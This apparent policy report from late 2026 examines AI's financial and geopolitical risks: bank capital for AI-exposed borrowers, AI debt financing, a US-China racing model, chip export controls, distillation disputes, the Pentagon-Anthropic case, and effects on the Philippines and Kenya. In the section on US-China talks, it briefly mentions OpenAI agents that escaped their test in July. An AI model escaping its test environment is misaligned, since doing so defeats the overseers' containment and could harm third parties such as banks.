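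Banks may hold the least capital against the borrowers AI threatens most. They treat a stable job and high pay as signs that someone is likely to repay, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are stable and well paid. In *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, Hurlin and Pérignon (2026) used a stress test to estimate how a lender would fare if AI displaced borrowers or pushed down their pay. They modelled these risks borrower by borrower, using artificial loans calibrated to the French mortgage market. In this simulation, as AI adoption intensifies, capital requirements rise six times more for the safest class of borrowers than for the riskiest.

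The way regulators calculate capital can produce part of such a gap. Many large banks use an international formula in which the capital requirement rises steeply with the chance of default when that chance is small, then more slowly as it grows. The table applies the formula to a €200,000 mortgage, assuming the bank loses 20% of the loan if the borrower defaults. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Hurlin and Pérignon.

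| Borrower | Yearly chance of default | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, before AI | 0.2% | €1,300 |
| Safe, after AI | 1.2% | €4,500 |
| Risky, before AI | 5% | €10,500 |
| Risky, after AI | 6% | €11,600 |

One extra percentage point of default risk adds about three times as much capital for the safe borrower as for the risky one, though a loan to the safe borrower still requires much less capital in total. A sixfold larger rise for bank managers and lawyers therefore reflects how little banks have set aside in case these borrowers run into trouble, and doesn't mean they would become worse risks than everyone else.

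A synthetic portfolio lets researchers vary the loss of income and see how much more capital a bank would need, without access to confidential loan records. But they have to assume how much income AI takes away, so the simulation can't show how many real borrowers will default. Artificial borrowers may also miss details that matter, such as whether both partners work in the same exposed occupation or have a year's pay saved. The finding that the risk would be concentrated among apparently safe borrowers is therefore more credible than the figure of six.

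### When AI replaces a company's product

Lenders can also lose money on companies that compete with AI, as they do in the Citrini scenario. Suppose a software company owes $500 million and pays the interest from its customers' subscriptions. If the customers start using AI to write their own tools, the company may default. The lenders can take over its code, but the code is worth much less now that customers can replace it using AI.

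Private credit funds do much of this lending. They lend directly to companies, using money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals, and many also borrow from banks. A bank can therefore lose money on a software company it has never lent to. If a fund's investors want their money back before its loans fall due, the fund has to limit withdrawals or sell loans at a discount. Limits prevent a rushed sale, but they leave investors without cash they may have counted on.

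Some of this strain is already visible. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes high withdrawal requests at several funds and notes that new AI models had led investors to reconsider the prospects of software companies early in the year. Worries about asset quality and valuations had also weakened confidence in private credit, so AI is only one of the causes.

### When the investment doesn't pay

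Until 2025 the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres mostly from their own cash flow, but they now need outside money. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects these companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the AI industry is borrowing more than the British government.

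*Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's broader count of debt issued for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, about five times the total for 2023. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same Fed report, puts such borrowing at about 31% of this year's bonds from highly rated non-financial companies, up from under 6% in 2023. This is compatible with the Bank of England's 8% because the Fed includes more borrowers and compares their debt with a smaller market.

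A chain of contracts determines who bears the loss if demand for AI falls short. Suppose a start-up borrows $800 million to buy chips, offers the chips as security and later defaults. If the chips now sell for $300 million, the lender loses $500 million. But if the chipmaker had guaranteed a resale value of $500 million, it would owe the lender $200 million, reducing the lender's loss to $300 million. The chipmaker would have to pay just as its own sales were falling. Such guarantees are common, as are long leases in which a hyperscaler promises to rent a data centre that another company has borrowed to build.

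Many of these promises don't appear as debt in a company's accounts. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase agreements, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The total includes commitments that may never cause a loss, such as the rent on a 15-year lease for a building the company uses profitably. But the company would still owe that rent if it no longer needed the building.

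Circular financing makes it harder to tell whether demand is real. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that hyperscalers and chip companies hold over $100 billion of shares in AI developers and cloud start-ups (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). These developers and start-ups will eventually need paying customers to replace their suppliers' money.

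Another weakness is that much of the debt runs for more than ten years, while a data centre can become outdated sooner if it can't house newer chips. Most loans so far have paid for buildings, which may keep some value. JP Morgan estimates that buying chips may require over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years, and nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful. Shortages have kept demand for old chips high, but more efficient new chips could make the old ones nearly worthless.

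Bond funds, life insurers and private-debt funds hold the riskier parts of this debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies and funds involved, including loans to some of the world's most profitable companies. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of that and the banks recovered 60% of the defaulted amount, the banks would lose about $40 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, large banks lost about $550 billion in a hypothetical recession and still had more capital than the required minimum. Direct losses on AI would therefore have to be far larger, or come on top of a deep recession, to endanger the big banks.

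In a severe scenario published by Bank of England staff in July, investors lose faith in AI's profitability and US shares fall 45% over six quarters. The extra interest companies pay over safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points, so a firm taking out a new $100 million loan pays $3.5 million more a year. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, about half of it because credit becomes more expensive and a little over a third because share prices fall. British banks withstood worse in two earlier stress tests.

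That result is reassuring, but it depends on government bond markets working normally throughout. The Bank's staff acknowledge that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets hadn't. AI companies' borrowing has also grown quickly. They made up only 1% of a major index of riskier US bonds at the end of 2025, but they issued 41% of new ones in the first half of 2026, not counting bonds that replaced old debt.

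### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares in AI companies have already fallen sharply. According to Morningstar, companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November before prices partly recovered. Investors had repeatedly changed their minds about how much AI companies would earn and how fast they could build data centres.

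A fall in share prices does most damage when investors have bought shares with borrowed money. Suppose a hedge fund puts in $100 million of its own, borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of shares. If prices fall 10%, its own stake shrinks to $60 million. To return to four dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, it has to sell $120 million of them, which pushes prices down further and forces other funds to sell. It may also sell government bonds to raise cash, so a fall in AI shares could raise borrowing costs even for a government with no connection to AI.

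Some of this happened in November. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that existing weaknesses amplified some market moves, but that little of the trouble spread from one market to another. The episode is decent evidence that the financial system can cope with a moderate fall, but much weaker evidence that it could cope with a fall of 45%, or one in which a big borrower defaults. Anthropic also raised a record sum on the stock market that month, so investors were still willing to pay for AI.

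AI trading software could make a future market fall worse. Barr warned that firms relying on AI models for trading might behave like a herd, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). If several models respond to bad news in the same way, the firms using them could all try to sell at once.

### Success for users, losses for investors

In their purest forms, the two dangers partly offset each other. If AI takes over office work at high prices, AI companies can repay their debts while some homeowners can't. If AI disappoints, data centres may fail but most workers keep their jobs, though some lose them in the recession that follows.

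However, AI could be very useful to its customers and still earn too little for its investors. If competition among developers and from open-weight models kept prices low, insurers could replace their claims staff cheaply while developers struggled to pay the rent on their data centres. Lenders would then face defaults on displaced workers' mortgages and on data-centre loans at the same time. For this to happen, AI would have to displace workers faster than anyone has yet observed.

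### Why lenders could probably cope

Banks are much stronger than before the 2008 financial crisis. US banks' capital is close to a record high, and the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes euro-area banks as well placed to absorb shocks. But regulators are loosening some of the rules that produced this strength. In December 2025 the Bank of England warned about AI share prices and, at the same time, made its first cut to British banks' capital requirements since 2008, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. It now also plans to relax its limits on banks' total borrowing.

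Household debt is also low by past standards in the UK, and in the US it is below its historical median relative to the economy. Most American homeowners have substantial equity in their homes, so the couple in the earlier example could usually sell and repay the bank. Savings give families more time to find work, particularly in the euro area, where households saved roughly 15% of their income in 2025, compared with about 5% in the US. These are averages, though, and some families have no savings.

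Higher interest rates are reducing this protection. About 6.5 million British households may see their mortgage payments rise over the next three years, typically by £100 a month, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). About a million that last fixed their rate before 2022 face a rise of around £200 within a year. Most people with a job can manage these increases.

Low unemployment makes an AI investment bust less worrying, because people with jobs can keep paying their debts while AI shares fall. But it offers little reassurance about mass displacement, which would begin by raising unemployment. Bank capital protects depositors in either case.

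### What central banks expect

None of the three central banks estimates the probability of a financial crisis caused by AI. The Bank of England, which sounds the most worried, thinks AI financing has made trouble more likely to spread and that several weaknesses could now do damage at once. The Fed calls the banking system sound but warns about fast-growing debt and complicated contracts. The ECB thinks euro-area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-banks.

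Barr worries more about hedge funds having to sell quickly than about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital. All three institutions therefore see the greater weakness outside the banks, where regulators know less about who owes what to whom.

People in financial markets have become more worried about AI. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 20 of 23 respondents (87%) named it among the leading threats to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring. The survey does not show how likely they think a shock is.

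### Plans for AI stress tests

The Bank of England has gone furthest in planning tests, though it has not decided on a test for mass job loss. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026), in March 2026 the Bank was preparing to model an AI shock and considering whether to include the resulting household and company defaults in its bank stress tests. Its July scenario covered only a collapse in AI valuations and left the labour market for later work.

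AI turmoil is also one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, which would include insurers and funds as well as banks. Officials had made no decision by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in AI valuations and should finish in 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will also test that year how financial firms would handle attacks that use advanced AI. That test will cover computer systems rather than loans.

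In the US, the Fed's annual stress test covers the big banks' AI exposures along with their other holdings, and an ordinary recession scenario captures some of the damage from job loss. But if the Fed assumes that defaults will follow the pattern of past recessions, the test may overestimate defaults among low-paid borrowers and underestimate them among the accountants and programmers whom banks now consider safest. Banks could check this by adding each borrower's occupation to the test, in line with Hurlin and Pérignon's approach.

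## How does rivalry between nations add to the pressure?

A government can make all the companies in its territory follow the same rule, which removes much of the pressure they put on one another. In Gan's model, such a rule makes a catastrophe far less likely. But a government cannot bind a rival country's companies, and it may fear that strict rules at home would let those companies get ahead.

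Agreements between states are also harder to enforce than contracts between companies, which can sue if the other side breaks the terms. If the United States and China agreed to limit how much computing power their developers use to train AI, no court could make either country comply, and each would have to work out for itself whether the other was cheating.

AI's military and economic advantages are hard to separate. A model that checks an insurer's software for errors can also look for weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid. A government that sees a rival buying chips can't tell which use the rival has in mind, so it may prepare for the military one.

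A government in a hurry to compete can also relax the laws on liability, privacy and employment that companies have to obey. People who have nothing to do with the competition then lose some protection. But governments have one reason for caution that companies lack, because they pay the unemployment benefits and lose the tax revenue when automation goes badly at home.

### When a closer race is safer

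*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models two states racing for a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 3. In every period, a state can wait or try to use a version of the technology that it knows how to build. Its most capable version is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster for both states. The version one level below is safer. Once a state reaches level 3, it can no longer cause a disaster.

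The winner gets 0 and the loser −e, while a disaster costs both of them 1. Enmity, e, lies between 0 and 1, so losing is bad but never as bad as a disaster. Leaving aside what the rival does in the same period, a state gains by acting now if

p × L > d

where p is the chance that the attempt ends the race (in victory or disaster), L is what the state can expect to lose by waiting, and d is the chance that the attempt causes a disaster. If two tied states both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so L is e/2. For a state that is behind and will probably lose, L is close to e.

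The table shows the results when p is 14%, the safer version carries a 1% risk of disaster, and the most capable version carries an 11% risk. The 1% and 11% figures come from one of the paper's illustrations. Tied states are both at level 2, and a state that is behind is at level 1, where even its best technology is basic and risky.

| Enmity | Tied states | A state that is behind | Chance of disaster in a tie | Chance of disaster with one state behind |
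|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Wait | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Use the safer version | Waits | 7% | Slightly under 7% |
| 0.9 | Use the safer version | Uses its best version | 7% | 41% |

A state that is behind is dangerous when it is very hostile and its technology works well enough to gamble on. When enmity is 0.9, it gambles because its 14% chance of ending the race, multiplied by 0.9, is 0.126, just above the 11% risk. If it caught up, it could have the same chance at a risk of only 1%, so closing the gap makes both states much safer. When enmity is 0.5, it prefers to wait, and closing the gap adds a little risk because two states are then using the technology instead of one. A state so far behind that its technology hardly works also waits, however hostile it is.

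Safety research can make disaster more likely in this model. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. Both states use their most capable version of the technology if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, but hold it back if the risk is above about 20%. Cutting that version's risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Further cuts would make disaster less likely, because both states would already be using that version.

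Lower enmity never increases the risk, so Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might do better to build trust between the rivals than to help one of them catch up or pull ahead.

The model assumes that one competitor wins permanently. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a related journal article, finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. A race would be safer if leads were brief and brought little advantage.

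### The case for speed and the case for caution

People who want their country to move fast on AI expect it to bring wealth and a military advantage. An economy that grows by 3% a year instead of 2% ends up about 10% larger after a decade, so its government can spend more on both the army and unemployment benefits. The military advantage would come in drones, cyberattacks and intelligence analysis. A breakthrough in software can spread through an army much faster than a new aircraft, so a country that comes second may have little time to respond. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

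Governments also want influence over standards. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. If most hospitals and banks abroad build their systems around American chips and models, American companies will more easily sell them the next version, and American officials will have more say over how the world tests AI for safety.

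People who want more caution reply that accidents don't stay in one country. Criminals have stolen US government cyberweapons and used them against people around the world. Rushing can also get a country's own people killed. Stafford and colleagues cite an estimate that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military switched rapidly to new aircraft. A government that cares most about winning may also let companies displace workers faster than the workers can find new jobs.

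Critics of racing also doubt that a lead lasts, because a rival can hire away researchers, read published papers or train its own model on the answers of the leader's model. If they are right, the US would have accepted the accidents and job losses for an advantage of a few months.

The two camps disagree about how much those months are worth. Speed can justify considerable disruption if a six-month lead is enough to repair a country's power grid before a rival can attack it, but the lead is worth much less if the rival catches up before anyone has put the new model to use. The camps also disagree about what China would do if America slowed down. If China would race regardless, America would give up its lead and remove only part of the danger, whereas if China would slow down too, the two countries could both be safer without losing much. Nobody has tested this, because neither country has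 held back long enough for the other to respond.

### American controls on chips

The US restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but it has changed the rules several times in two years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. According to *Enforcement pause has limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters still need a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. The Commerce Department restated this older requirement in May 2026.

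The government has also eased some controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials review sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse. The H200 is a second-tier chip, but it is the most advanced one China can buy.

The latest rule, dated 16 November 2026, covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Earlier controls covered physical chips, so a Chinese developer could train its models on American chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia and some other countries now have to identify their end users. Sellers also need new licences to ship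 advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

These controls protect an American lead by keeping some computing power out of Chinese hands, but they don't help the US secure supplies it lacks. They also invite retaliation. In September 2025 the US extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for motors, chips and missiles. After Trump and Xi met, the US suspended its rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), and China suspended its new rare-earth controls.

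China's commerce ministry promised further countermeasures if the US keeps the November rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one suspected smuggler of Nvidia chips to avoid a "blow up" with China, so fear of retaliation may already be affecting American policy.

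Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls may hold China back for some time. But he also considers Chinese AI models good enough to be dangerous. A rival that has capable AI models but is short of chips is more like the frustrated laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues than a rival that has given up.

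### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, including 23 in AI and 12 in solar power. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 of them and restrict the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key national infrastructure. They would also cover some methods of designing AI chips in stacked layers.

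Most foreign users would notice little change. The draft applies when a company deploys a model overseas that contains restricted technology, but not when customers abroad use a model through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already released as open source. A Brazilian company could therefore keep using a Chinese chatbot or an open-weight model it had downloaded, but might have to wait for Beijing's approval before a Chinese supplier installed a restricted system in its data centre.

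China's draft export controls could make its supply more secure by keeping sensitive data and designs in the country. China calls the draft routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But a licensing system would also let Beijing withhold technology in a dispute. The solar controls could be more useful for this than the AI ones, because China dominates solar panel manufacturing, while AI buyers can also turn to American companies.

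### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs) without permission. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies have collected billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries.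 The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say it is the core of these companies' strategy.

Distillation is cheap, since ten billion tokens at $15 per million would cost $150,000, a tiny sum compared with the cost of training a leading model. The quantity also raises doubts about the word "core", because it is less than 0.1% of the nearly 15 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But a small number of excellent answers can still matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns how to reason through problems. Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers keep up, though it is unclear from these figures how far behind they would be without it. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry instead credits basic research and sustained investment.

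The US has since imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets. In October it banned DeepSeek's AI from federal civilian agencies. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, reports that the government was worried about servers in China and about sensitive data reaching Beijing. The ban makes government data safer with little disruption, because the agencies can easily buy American models. The sanctions carry a greater risk of trade retaliation. They punish companies for past copying, but developers still have to detect suspicious customers themselves to stop the next attempt. China has promised "all necessary measures" in response to both.

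### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has also treated one of the country's leading AI developers as a security risk. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain.

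On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Law360) reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that companies now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

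The Pentagon reasonably worries that an army that relies on a model could be in trouble if the supplier restricted its use in the middle of an operation. The designation reduces that risk. But only a few companies make leading models, so excluding one leaves the military more dependent on the rest and more exposed if one of them fails.

Foreign retaliation is unlikely, since the target is American. The greater danger may be that developers become less cautious. Fewer will refuse a dangerous use if refusing can lose them government contracts that a rival is willing to accept.

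### Has rivalry weakened rules at home?

American officials have often cited competition with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly. In January 2025, Trump revoked an order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that American companies needed freedom from burdensome rules to win the race. At a summit of Pacific leaders in November 2026, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

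These decisions don't prove that rivalry caused the lighter rules. The same administration has cut regulation in areas where China is not a serious competitor, so it might have loosened AI rules anyway. China faces the same rivalry, yet since September 2025 it has required companies to label AI-generated content. Rivalry has also led Washington to add rules, including the requirement that foreign data centres identify their users. Rivalry's clearest effect has been to give opponents of domestic regulation a good argument, since any rule that slows American developers can appear to help China.

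In Europe the evidence is weaker still. The EU's AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. It presented the delay as part of a plan to make European companies more competitive, which suggests that rivalry played a part. But it also said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The proposal left in place the main duties on developers of the most capable models, which had applied since August 2025. Those would have been the obvious duties to delay if the main aim had been to help Europe compete to build better models.

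### Talks between the US and China

Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that states can't cooperate robustly on new technologies because they are uncertain what the technology will do and differ in their ability to develop it. A state that expects to win has little reason to accept limits, and no state can be sure what it would be giving up. So far, the US and China have mostly agreed on measures that wouldn't slow either of them down.

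CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to the channel in September 2026. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a more modest result, with the two sides continuing an AI dialogue and discussing how to notify each other of incidents. In October, Chan still described the notification system as an American proposal.

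Such a channel could be valuable even if it did nothing to slow the race. If the OpenAI agents that escaped their test in July had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if Beijing believed it, and it might not, because a government that had attacked the bank would have good reason to send the same message.

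The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human taking part. This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. A human is involved whether an officer has ten seconds to approve a list of targets or spends an hour checking it, and the other country can't see which is happening.

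The talks haven't stopped either government from adding restrictions. Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A month earlier, China's commerce ministry had condemned the American sanctions in a statement that also called on the US to make good use of the AI dialogue. The talks could still lower the risk if they make each side less afraid of losing to the other, and so give it less reason to gamble. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide what happens to their tariff truce.

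## What happens to countries that buy AI instead of building it?

Most countries take part in the contest between the United States and China only as customers. They can still gain a great deal from AI, just as countries without a car industry gained from cars. But depending on foreign AI can also hurt them. Foreign clients may stop hiring their workers, their companies may send a foreign supplier money they used to spend on local wages, and that supplier or its government may cut off the service.

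### Call centres and coding for foreign clients

When an American insurer automates claims work in Manila, the Philippines loses the wages, while Americans get nearly all the benefit through lower premiums or higher profits. The Philippines also loses dollars it needs to pay for imports such as fuel. Workers also lose wages when the insurer automates claims work in Ohio, but the benefits go to other people in the same country.

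The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, roughly 8% of GDP. It is still growing. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million.

In July 2026 the industry's association nevertheless cut its targets for 2028. It had hoped for $59 billion in revenue and 2.5 million jobs, and now expects $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion and 1.85 million to 2.14 million jobs. At the lower end, the industry would employ 50,000 fewer people than in 2025. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) quotes the association's president as saying that the value each worker creates will now matter more than the number of workers. But the new targets work out to $23,400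 to $23,600 in revenue per worker, which is no more than the old target of about $23,600.

AI could be one reason, because clients may demand lower prices when it speeds up the work. But the old target would have required employment to grow by 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025, so it was probably too ambitious anyway. American proposals to bring call centres home may also discourage clients from expanding in the Philippines.

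Employment totals can also hide lost pay. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes "floating status", which lets Philippine employers suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them. The outsourcing company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 people. Former employees said they lost their jobs because Verizon, an American client, had ended its contract, and their complaint does not show that AI was the cause.

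Forecasts for India's much larger software and services industry conflict. IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026) reports that the rating agency Crisil expects two weak years, partly because clients are using AI as a reason to renegotiate contracts. A month later, IANS's *Indian IT sector’s revenue growth to remain stable at 6 pc* (2026) reports a steadier forecast, with AI adoption as a source of growth. In November, the industry association Nasscom said AI could shrink the markets for software maintenance and call centres, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026).

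### Freelancers in Kenya

Online freelancers have less protection than call-centre staff because clients can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) examines freelance writing, virtual assistance, transcription and software development in Kenya. Latif divided each kind of work into tasks and used GPT-4 to produce initial ratings of the tasks on five traits, such as how much a task depends on context. Latif then checked the ratings against job adverts and interviews.

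The ratings lead to three scores between 0 and 1 for each task. Substitution (S) measures how far AI could replace most of the labour, automation (A) how far it could do the whole task alone, and enhancement (E) how far it could help the worker. Latif combines them into a measure of how much the work will change:

disruption = 1 − (1 − S)(1 − A)(1 − E)

For drafting an article, the scores are 0.45, 0.29 and 0.71, so disruption is 0.89. The average across the four occupations is 0.91. This is less alarming than it sounds, because three middling scores of 0.5 would already give 0.875, and the formula counts helping a worker as just as disruptive as replacing one.

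A second score, vulnerability, is more useful for judging harm. It runs from −1 to 1, rising when AI replaces a freelancer's paid work and falling when AI helps the freelancer, especially with unpaid tasks such as applying for jobs. The average is 0.21, with developers the most vulnerable at 0.37 and writers the least at 0.05. Writers score low partly because 35% of their work is unpaid. But if AI helps every writer apply faster, they may all send more applications for the same number of jobs.

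Job market evidence also casts doubt on the low score for writers. Latif cites research on freelancing platforms that found demand for writing and programming fell after ChatGPT's release, with one estimate of a 24% drop in jobs. Fewer new freelancers entered these fields, but some writers began bidding for programming work, which increased competition there. Latif notes that 24% is close to the average vulnerability score of 0.21, but the score isn't a share of jobs, so the match doesn't confirm the model.

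Latif also surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi in 2024 and interviewed 20 of them. Writers were the most worried about AI, although they rank as the safest in the model. Overall, respondents were only moderately worried, and 79% thought they could move to other work if AI took over part of theirs.

Latif argues that low wages and flexible roles delay automation. One customer service agent moved to handling requests behind the scenes after her American employer automated its replies to customers. Low pay can also protect workers because employers save less by replacing them. If AI costs the equivalent of $6 an hour, it can undercut an American who earns $20 but not a Kenyan who earns $4.

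Latif did not measure how fast employers automate, so the evidence for this delay comes from interviews and earlier research. Cheaper AI would also weaken the protection, and at $2 an hour it would undercut both workers. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the price of using some leading models has fallen by over 99%. One developer who was optimistic in March 2024 told Latif six months later that he was struggling to find similar work.

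### Profits and taxes

When a Kenyan company replaces its staff with foreign AI, wages that those workers spent in Nairobi become revenue for a developer in California. Kenya can tax only part of that revenue. A tax introduced in December 2024 takes 3% of what foreign companies earn from selling digital services in Kenya.

Suppose a Kenyan insurer pays its clerks a total of $1 million a year, and they pay $200,000 of it in income tax. The insurer then replaces them with an AI system.

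| | AI costs $400,000 a year | AI costs $900,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax lost | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 30% tax on the insurer's extra profit | $180,000 | $30,000 |
| 3% tax on the developer's sales | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| Net loss to the Kenyan government | $8,000 | $143,000 |

The government loses little tax revenue if the AI is cheap and the insurer keeps the savings as taxable profit, but far more if the AI is expensive, because most of the old wage bill then goes abroad. The loss would also be larger if competition forced the insurer to pass its savings on to customers, though customers would gain and pay some of the money back in sales taxes.

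A higher tax on foreign developers would help, but it can provoke retaliation. Canada dropped a 3% tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend that countries coordinate their taxes, which would make them harder to pressure one at a time.

### When the supplier can cut off access

A foreign technology supplier has already disrupted a company in India. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. India does not recognise those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

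That dispute did not involve AI, but many companies get their AI through the same American cloud providers. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024. Chinese customers could switch to domestic models, but customers in most other countries would need another foreign supplier.

The damage depends on how quickly a customer can switch. A law firm that uses a chatbot to summarise documents could change supplier in a day. A hospital that has built its records system around one model and laid off its clerks might need months.

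A foreign system can also cause trouble while working normally. Schellekens (2025), chief economist for Asia and the Pacific at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), warns in a presentation of the UNDP report *The Next Great Divergence* that countries with weak regulation may come to rely on foreign "black box" systems they cannot audit. If such a system wrongly refuses a family welfare payments, officials may be unable to explain why or correct the error.

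### Will poorer countries fall further behind?

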